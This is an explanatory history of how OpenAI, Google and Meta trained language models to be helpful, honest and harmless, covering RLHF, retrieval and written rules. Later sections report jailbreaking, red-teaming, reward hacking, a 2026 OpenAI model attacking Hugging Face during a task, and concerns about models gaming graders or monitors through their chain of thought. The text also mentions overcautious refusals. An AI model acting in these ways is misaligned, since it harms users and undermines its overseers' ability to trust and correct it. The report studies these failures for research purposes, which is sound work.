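# How OpenAI, Google and Meta worked to make language models helpful and harmless after ChatGPT

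## What existed before ChatGPT

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free conversational assistant built on such a model, to the general public. Besides producing fluent text, an assistant has to do what the user asks, avoid making things up, and refuse some requests. A year before ChatGPT's release, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had summarized these requirements as helpful, honest and harmless, or HHH.

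OpenAI, Google and Meta all pursued some version of that aim. OpenAI put most emphasis on training models with human judgements, Google on tying answers to sources readers could check, and Meta on publishing its models and training recipe for others to use.

### Why predicting text does not make an assistant

A model that has learned only to predict text is called a base model. To make one, engineers take an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and have the model guess each next token (a word or a fragment of a word). After each round of guesses, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Nothing in the procedure marks some text as requests and other text as replies.

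GPT-3 could continue a request instead of answering it. Given the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", it might well respond with more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old and then one about the big bang (Fortune, 2022). This is a reasonable prediction, since the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind a model called InstructGPT, described the prediction objective as "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

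Base models also reproduce the falsehoods and abuse found in text from the web. Newer base models have the same limitations. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small model from the recent Ministral family continuing an instruction as if it were ordinary prose.

GPT-3 may still have had the material for a good answer about the moon. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that further training mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already has, because this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original run. This is a developer's interpretation of its own results, but the small amount of extra training makes it plausible. If so, the practical task was to get the model to give the explanation for a child that it could already produce.

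### Three ways to steer a model

A model with weights θ assigns probability p_θ(y | x) to a reply y after an input x, which here is the request about the moon landing. A developer can change the weights θ, or leave them alone and add something to the input.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, someone writes a good reply for a six-year-old, perhaps four short sentences about a rocket and two astronauts, and further training makes similar replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several replies and pick the best, and engineers train the model towards the replies people prefer. All such training after the base model is called post-training. Afterwards, the user can type only the request and get an explanation. However, each change to how the model should behave requires more examples and another round of training.

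Prompting adds text c to the input without changing the model's weights, so the reply comes from p_θ(y | c, x). For example, a developer might place an invented conversation before the question about the moon, in which a patient assistant tells a child about volcanoes. The most likely continuation is then another patient explanation. Askell and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 fictional conversations to get base models to behave like assistants. Writing such inputs is called prompt engineering. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's conversation.

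Retrieval supplies documents. Software searches a collection for passages about Apollo 11 and puts them in the input beside the request, so the model can take names and dates from the passages and need not reproduce them from its weights. The usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, most of whom worked at Facebook AI Research, part of the company now called Meta. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One component, the retriever, gave each passage z a probability p_η(z | x) of being the right one for the input. Another, the generator, wrote a reply with the passage in view. In one version of the system the two combine as

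p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the few passages that the retriever rates highest. A reply scores well if the best-matching passages make it probable. Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update what the system knew by swapping in a new set of passages, with no retraining. If astronauts land on the moon again, the collection needs a new article and the model can stay as it is.

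Retrieved documents don't teach a model how to respond to a user, however. An encyclopaedia entry on Apollo 11 doesn't show a base model how to write for a six-year-old, so the model may just continue in the style of an encyclopaedia. Changing that takes some prompting or fine-tuning. Retrieval and fine-tuning overlapped from the start. Lewis and colleagues trained their retriever and generator together, and presented RAG as a recipe for fine-tuning.

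### What the three words mean

Askell and colleagues gave only brief notes on each word. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, concisely and efficiently. It asks for details when it needs them, and ideally redirects a request that rests on a bad idea. (Their example is a person who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions and a dreadful choice for the purpose.)

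An honest assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, which means that claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. It should also be honest about its own abilities. Askell and colleagues added that imitating the replies of a seemingly humble and honest expert is not enough. A base model is trained to imitate text, so learning to predict text doesn't ensure that it is honest in this sense, even if its replies sound modest.

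A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, whether direct or implied. It politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and ideally recognises disguised requests for such help. It also takes care when giving advice that could have serious consequences.

Askell and colleagues chose "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" because the three words are "simple and memorable" and seem to capture most of what people want from an aligned AI. An appendix to their paper shows that the choice was largely practical. If being harmed is never in a person's best interest, and failing to act in a person's best interest always counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness are a single requirement. Honesty is part of that requirement too, if it matters because people value it. They kept the words separate because it is easier in practice to distinguish active harm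 from a withheld benefit, and because honesty deserves attention of its own. By the same reasoning, they considered a fourth H, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as the humans intended. The list is best read as a set of failures to watch for, since it is not a complete account of good conduct and they didn't present it as one.

The criteria can conflict even when only one person's interests are at stake. An honest opinion of someone's poem, for example, may hurt the poet's feelings. Askell and colleagues considered such conflicts superficial, because all three criteria could in principle reduce to that person's interests. Conflicts between people are harder. Helping someone build a bomb harms its intended victims, and no assistant can be fully aligned with two people who want incompatible things, so someone has to decide whom it should serve.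 Askell and colleagues also accepted that judgements of harm vary with culture and context, and they made those who deploy the system responsible for defining alignment.

The formula spread anyway, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) described its three criteria as widely adopted but "quite subjective". Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) supported that complaint with examples in *PRIORITIZATION FIRST, PRINCIPLES SECOND*. They collected seven different definitions of helpfulness, each from a different research setting. They also imagined a user who asks for a post promoting militaristic aggression, is refused, and then asks for one in favour of a strong national defence. The second request looks innocent, but whether it is harmful depends on the history and intent behind it. This is a good objection to any test of harm that looks only at wording. Their treatment of honesty is less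 convincing, because they present the original notion as mainly a matter of factual accuracy, when Askell and colleagues had already asked for calibration and for candour about the model's limits.

### The work began before the chatbot

Companies took up these problems before ChatGPT became famous. Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to work published in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, which researchers then extended to summarising text. In January 2021, OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT on its API, the interface through which customers' software sends text to its models. It made InstructGPT the default there on 27 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, and called this the first application of its alignment research to a product. The news site Axios covered the change the same day in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), which quoted Jan Leike, who led alignment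 research at OpenAI, on the gap between predicting a word and safely doing what a user wants.

OpenAI (2022) announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. The conversational format and free access were new to the public. The Decoder's launch report, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, noted that DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, another chatbot that learned from human feedback and could also search the internet.

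### How each firm worded the aim

OpenAI adopted the formula almost unchanged. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that help users solve their tasks, that don't fabricate information or mislead, and that cause no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. They credited the wording to Askell and colleagues. Amanda Askell is also a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, for work she did at OpenAI before she joined Anthropic.

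They measured truthfulness instead of honesty, though, because testing honesty would require comparing a model's output with what the model "believes", and they saw no way to infer the beliefs of a black box. A statement is truthful if it matches the world. A model that gives 1969 as the year of the first crewed moon landing is truthful on that point, whatever it "believes". They counted invented details in tasks where the input contains all the information needed, and they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They conceded that these tests capture only a small part of truthfulness.

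OpenAI also reduced harmlessness to narrower questions. At first, the people who rated outputs judged whether each one was "potentially harmful", but this took too much guesswork about how someone might use the text. OpenAI then asked them more specific questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

Google started from a different vocabulary. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, presented a family of dialogue models and judged them on quality, safety and groundedness. Quality meant that a reply makes sense, fits the particular context and is interesting. The safety objectives drew on Google's published AI principles. Groundedness has an exact definition:

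groundedness = (replies with claims about the external world that authoritative sources can support) ÷ (all replies with claims about the external world)

A remark like "That's a great idea" therefore doesn't affect the score. Thoppilan and colleagues noted that a grounded reply can still be false, since its source may be wrong, but readers can judge the source. Their scheme measures helpfulness only for models in particular roles, such as teaching.

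DeepMind, then a sister company of Google under Alphabet, developed Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) aimed for dialogue that is "helpful, correct, and harmless". They said they had borrowed the formula from Anthropic and replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They broke the three goals down into 23 rules, including bans on making threatening statements and claiming to have feelings.

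*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) used the shortest wording, collecting human preferences for Meta under two headings, helpfulness and safety. Meta kept the two separate because they can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but are unsafe under Meta's guidelines. Annotators did not score honesty separately, though Meta did address factual accuracy by giving extra weight to the most factual sources in the base model's training text.

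All three companies kept helpfulness and harm as criteria in some form, but they replaced honesty with truthfulness, groundedness or correctness, or stopped treating it separately. OpenAI and DeepMind gave methodological reasons for this, which seem sound but limited. Anthropic had trouble with the word too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) kept "honest" in the definition, but its researchers judged that they had barely begun to address the problem. The substitutes for honesty are easier to score, but they test less, because a model can state a true fact, and even cite a good source for it, while giving a wrong impression of how reliable it is.

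The table runs from the first RAG system to Google's Gemini models, with ChatGPT's release in bold.

| Date | Organisation | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Facebook AI (now Meta) | Lewis and colleagues introduce retrieval-augmented generation |
| January 2021 | OpenAI | An early InstructGPT goes live on the API |
| December 2021 | Anthropic | Askell and colleagues define "helpful, honest and harmless" |
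| January 2022 | Google | Thoppilan and colleagues describe LaMDA |
| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT becomes the default on the API |
| March 2022 | OpenAI | Ouyang and colleagues publish the InstructGPT method |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | Researchers publish an assistant trained with RLHF |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | Glaese and colleagues present Sparrow |
| **30 November 2022** | **OpenAI** | **ChatGPT opens to the public** |
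| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 appears |
| March 2023 | Google | The chatbot Bard opens to its first public users |
| July 2023 | Meta | Touvron and colleagues release Llama 2 |
| December 2023 | Google | Gemini appears |

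## OpenAI: fine-tuning on human preferences

OpenAI argued that a developer could train a model to follow users' intentions, so that customers would not need elaborate prompts to get good answers. Part of the argument was financial. The extra training cost little compared with GPT-3's original training, yet people preferred the answers of a small tuned model to those of an untuned model more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers gave its models, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

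### Learning from example answers

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI needed prompts that contained instructions, but customers of plain GPT-3 seldom typed instructions into it, presumably because it was bad at following them. OpenAI therefore asked its labellers, about 40 contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, to write some. They wrote arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on what people on the API waiting list had said they wanted to do. OpenAI trained an early model on this material, let customers try it on a web page, and collected the prompts they typed.

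Most of the later prompts came from that page. OpenAI accepted at most 200 from any one user and removed personal information from the prompts it trained on. In a sample that labellers sorted by type, 46% were requests to generate text, such as a story about a bear who befriends a seal, and only 12% were open questions.

For about 13,000 prompts, labellers wrote the answer they thought the user wanted. They saw only the prompt, so they could misread the user's intention. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. This works just like the original training, except that the model now predicts a labeller's answer.

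Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which would normally be a reason to stop, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving. Predicting a labeller's exact words evidently differs from writing an answer the labeller would like, which is a good reason to measure what people like directly.

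### Turning rankings into scores

For each of about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI had its models write between 4 and 9 answers and asked a labeller to rank them. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36.

Ouyang and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs one number, r(x, y). They started with a model that they had already tuned on demonstrations and replaced the layer that predicts tokens with one that produces a score. Their reward model had 6 billion weights, even when they used it to tune the 175-billion-weight model, because training a larger one took a lot of compute and could be unstable.

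Suppose a labeller prefers answer y_w to answer y_l. The reward model's scores imply a probability for that choice:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training reduces the loss, which is −log P. For example, a labeller might compare two answers to the request about the moon landing, one in four plain sentences and the other a correct but dense paragraph on orbital mechanics. The reward model gives the plain answer 1.2 and the dense one 0.2, so the implied probability that the labeller prefers the plain answer is σ(1.2 − 0.2) ≈ 0.73. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the labeller picks the dense answer, which had an implied probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31.

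Training then moves the two scores further apart or closer together. The size of each correction is proportional to 1 − P, so the surprising choice produces a correction almost three times as large as the expected one (0.73 against 0.27). The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

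The full loss averages over every pair in a ranking:

loss(θ) = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

Here θ stands for the reward model's weights and E for the average over the data. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, since each answer appears in K − 1 of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also took less computation because the reward model had to run on each answer only once.

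Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected more than the tastes of particular labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of choices in the unseen group and 72.4% in the groups they had trained on. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would. But labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons, and a single score can't match both preferences.

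### Training against the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model answers one of about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers, so training can cover many more of them than labellers could rank.

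This creates an obvious danger. A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a language model under pressure to score well may find answers that exploit its mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimization. OpenAI's remedy was to penalise the model for drifting too far from the version it had trained on demonstrations, the SFT model. The complete objective, which training tries to make large, is

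objective(φ) = E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E_pretrain[log π_RL(x)]

π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights φ, gives to an answer, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model gives to the same answer. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1, chosen here for easy arithmetic. An answer with a score of 1.2 that has become ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23, which leaves 0.97. A strange answer might score 1.5, but if it has become a million times as likely, the penalty is 1.38 and only 0.12 remains. The model can still change its behaviour, but it needs a bigger improvement in score to justify a bigger change.

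The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues added it to protect abilities that reinforcement learning was weakening. They use "InstructGPT" to mean a model trained with this term unless they say otherwise.

OpenAI could repeat the cycle by having labellers rank the improved model's answers and training a new reward model on the rankings, though in practice most of the comparisons used answers from SFT models. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, labellers put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues said they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that prioritising them in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

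### What people preferred

For the main test, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Several models answered each prompt, and labellers chose between the answers and rated each one's quality from 1 to 7.

Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, labellers chose InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

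To test whether GPT-3 just needed a better prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the user's request that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. They chose the text that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. It helped, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons, give or take 4 points. Training on demonstrations worked better than the prompt, and adding reinforcement learning worked better still. These results are good evidence for OpenAI's approach, although two people working for an hour each were unlikely to find the best possible prompt.

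The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of the model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

OpenAI also compared human feedback with a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. FLAN and T0 are large collections of standard language tasks, such as classifying a sentence or answering a question about a passage, each with an instruction. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, probably because such collections favour tasks with answers a computer can mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made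 up about 57%.

InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, even though over 96% of its training data was English. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Ouyang and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how common it was. They also noted that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

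### Truthfulness and toxicity

The gains in truthfulness are harder to judge. In tasks such as summarising, InstructGPT added details that weren't in the input 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. But in the results section, which relies on human ratings, Ouyang and colleagues call the improvements "small but significant" and report that the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The human ratings deserve more weight, because the acknowledgements thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores had overstated the gains.

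Human feedback also taught the model some bad habits. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had instructed labellers to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the reward model had learned to give higher scores to answers that sounded humble, which Askell and colleagues had warned was not the same as honesty.

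OpenAI measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model into offensive language. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. InstructGPT was also no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to pairs of sentences.

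These results make sense because labellers had put helpfulness first. InstructGPT was better at doing what people asked, even when they asked for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, and planned to train later versions to refuse some instructions.

### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some things GPT-3 could already do. Its performance fell on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use capable models without aligning them.

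To reduce the declines on these tests, OpenAI added a pretraining term to the objective, which mixed in training on ordinary text. This reduced the declines on all the tests, with little effect on labellers' preferences, and InstructGPT even surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. OpenAI also tried the simpler solution of increasing β to hold the model closer to its starting point, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. Mixing in text from the web may also bring back behaviour that the rest of the training is meant to remove.

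### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT for conversation. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

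To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers talk to the chatbot. The company picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. It then used the reward model to train the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

ChatGPT's developers did not regard it as a technical leap. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, published about three months after the launch, OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ much in raw ability on standard benchmarks. He thought ChatGPT was easier to use and quicker to infer what people wanted, and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. Liam Fedus, another developer, said that the conversational data had made a big difference.

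Leike said the raters' rules of good conversation required the assistant to ask follow-up questions when a request is unclear, say that it is an AI system, avoid claiming abilities it doesn't have, and refuse when a user asks for something it isn't supposed to do. He said nobody had explicitly told ChatGPT to say "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but raters ranked answers with that line highly. In its launch announcement, OpenAI listed overuse of the phrase among the model's faults. It also said ChatGPT was excessively wordy, which it blamed on over-optimization and trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. In both cases, the training had worked as designed and reinforced what raters liked in individual answers.

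False statements were a harder problem, and OpenAI gave three reasons why. First, reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, since a rater can prefer a wrong answer. OpenAI had explored one way round this with WebGPT, a model that looked things up on the web. Second, training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Third, demonstrations could mislead the model, because they reflect what the trainer knows, while the right answer depends on what the model has learned. For example, if a trainer writes that Michael Collins stayed in lunar orbit during Apollo 11, a model that already has this fact learns to state it, but a model that lacks it may learn to give a plausible name whenever someone asks for one.

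### Launch and first updates

OpenAI treated the release of ChatGPT as a "research preview", a way to collect feedback on a technology that was already two years old. Members of the team told MIT Technology Review that they held ChatGPT to the same standard as earlier models. Staff and outside groups tried to make it fail, a practice called red-teaming, and selected users tested it for a few months. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the testers found unwanted outputs, but that GPT-3.5 also produced all of them.

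Schulman said the biggest concern was the model's tendency to fabricate things. The team reasoned that InstructGPT and similar models were already available, so they could release ChatGPT as long as it was better. Limited evaluations suggested that it was somewhat safer and more factual. Being better than existing models was a reasonable standard for a replacement on the API, but it gave little indication of what would happen when tens of millions of people used the model, many of them trying to find its flaws. The team hadn't expected an audience of that size, and Leike admitted that they didn't understand what was driving ChatGPT's popularity.

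OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times over the next three months. One priority was preventing jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt to trick the model into breaking its rules. The researchers had one chatbot attack another with text that might make it misbehave, and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. They also looked for the worst examples the public had found, including malicious code for stealing credit card numbers, and used them to restrain later versions. A separate filter, the Moderation API, warned about or blocked some unsafe content, though OpenAI expected it to miss some cases and flag some harmless ones.

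### GPT-4: experts and rubrics

OpenAI brought more specialised judgement into this process for GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a long safety document called a system card, says that OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to red-team the model. A chemist can recognise a dangerous step in a chemical synthesis that an ordinary labeller may miss. OpenAI used the experts' findings to collect more training data, including data that taught GPT-4 to refuse requests for help in making dangerous chemicals.

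The report also introduced rule-based reward models. Each is GPT-4 itself, used as a classifier with a human-written rubric. The classifier takes the answer, usually with the prompt, and sorts it into a category: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (evasive or rambling, for example), an answer with disallowed content, or a safe answer that doesn't refuse. The system rewards a refusal in the desired style when the prompt asks for instructions for a bomb, and an answer when the prompt is harmless. This reward is added to the one from the model trained on human preferences.

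A rubric has three advantages over comparisons. People can read and debate it, they can change it without collecting thousands of new rankings, and it can penalise unnecessary refusals directly. But the classifier is another language model with its own weaknesses, and someone still has to decide what the rubric should contain.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the first two figures are relative changes, which don't show how often GPT-4 still went wrong. GPT-4 was also a more capable base model, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new safety training.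 OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks could still get round that training.

Post-training also had a drawback that InstructGPT's tests hadn't covered. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but the post-trained version was much less so. Askell and colleagues had included calibration in their definition of honesty, so by this measure the training that made GPT-4 safer and more useful also made it less honest.

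### Writing the rules down

A ranking records which answer a labeller preferred, but not why. OpenAI's rubrics and its instructions to labellers contained some of the reasons, but users couldn't see how the company wanted its models to behave overall. In May 2024 OpenAI published a first draft of the *Model Spec*, which described the behaviour it wanted. The draft contained broad objectives, such as helping users and benefiting humanity; firm rules, such as not providing hazardous information; and default behaviours that users or developers could change. It also ranked OpenAI's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's.

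In one of its examples, the model should refuse to give a user tips on getting away with shoplifting. It should help a user who says they run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, even though the answer could also help a thief. A labeller might make the same choice by instinct, but the written version includes a reason that other people can dispute, which is that the model should assume good intentions unless it has evidence of bad ones.

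OpenAI first intended the document as guidance for its researchers and the people who produced data for RLHF, and said it would explore whether models could learn from the text directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this, using the company's written safety policies. The method applies to reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

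It begins with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. The researchers give this model a prompt together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and it writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the researchers keep the good ones. They then remove the policy from the input and fine-tune the model on the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer that remain. As a result, the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it when nobody has supplied the text. (This is a form of context distillation, in which developers train a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with one.)

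The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a grader that scored the model's answers using the policy. They hid the chain of thought from the grader in this step because a model rewarded for reasoning that looked safe could learn to write reassuring reasoning while doing something else.

Deliberative alignment doesn't require people to write or rank safety answers. Guan and colleagues reported that it made OpenAI's o1 model both harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests, two goals that usually conflict. This may be because the model can consult a rule instead of relying only on how closely a new request resembles the harmful ones in its training data. In the system card for two later reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI again credited the method with enabling the models to reason about the company's safety policies when a prompt might be unsafe.

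OpenAI continued to learn from users' reactions alongside its written rules, and in April 2025 it had to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later changed the rules too, moving away from training models to either answer or refuse and towards "safe completions", which help as far as safety allows.

### Reinforcement learning in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. InstructGPT was trained on single answers, each scored separately, but a model that works for hours has many more chances to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how such a model, during limited use inside the company, failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's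 alignment and added monitoring before it restored limited access. It had responded in much the same way to the failures that the public found in ChatGPT.

Over-optimization had also become more serious. A chatbot that exploits its reward model may just write long answers, but an agent can do something risky that earns a high score without completing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. In July 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. The following month, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the incident had added urgency to its work on safeguards at every stage of training. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that these included extra controls during reinforcement learning to discourage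 reward hacking, deception and attempts to get round safeguards.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a detailed, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI described equally rigorous ones for AI as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

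Many of the proposed guidelines concern what the training rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists several. Developers should clean their training data using AI agents and manual review to avoid accidentally rewarding hacks, and should adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which training cannot proceed. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that monitors can still use it to spot misbehaviour. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

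Guan and colleagues had already taken that precaution with the chain of thought in 2024, but OpenAI did not always keep to it. In some training runs for recent models, graders mistakenly had access to the chains of thought, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's investigation. The reviewer, whose organisation studies AI safety, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor. Anthropic had made the same mistake in some of its training.

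The graders in these runs are language models that read a record of the agent's actions and score it. In 2022, a reward model trained on labellers' rankings did the scoring. A faulty grader can affect a whole training run. Ouyang and colleagues had written that alignment techniques should be one of several tools for making models safe. OpenAI still held that position in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which explains that the company restricts what models can access during research because it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment to prevent harm.

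## Google: grounded answers and a guarded release

People trusted Google's search engine for facts, and a chatbot that made things up could damage that trust. Google's researchers argued that a conversational model should check its claims against outside sources, and that software should remove unsafe replies before users saw them. The company also preferred to show such a system to small groups before widening access. OpenAI shared some of these ideas and had built a model that searched the web, but ChatGPT launched without search, and anyone could sign up.

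### How LaMDA rated its own replies

Google built LaMDA in three sizes, the largest with 137 billion weights, and trained it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and other web text. Thoppilan and colleagues then had crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, judge its replies. Asking only whether a reply made sense was too easy a test, because a simple program that answers every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "Ok" scores 70% for sensibleness, more than some large dialogue models. The crowdworkers therefore also judged whether each reply was specific and interesting. If someone says they love Eurovision, "Me too" makes sense, but it isn't specific because it would fit many other remarks.

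For safety, crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with the model. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to make the model break Google's safety objectives. Other crowdworkers then marked each reply against the objectives. A reply counted as safe if at least two out of three found no violation of any given objective.

Google used these labels to fine-tune LaMDA to rate replies as well as write them. In the training examples, the name of a quality such as "interesting" or "unsafe" came after the reply, followed by a 1 or a 0, and the model learned to predict the number. The same model could then write a reply and, by processing a few more tokens, estimate how people would rate it.

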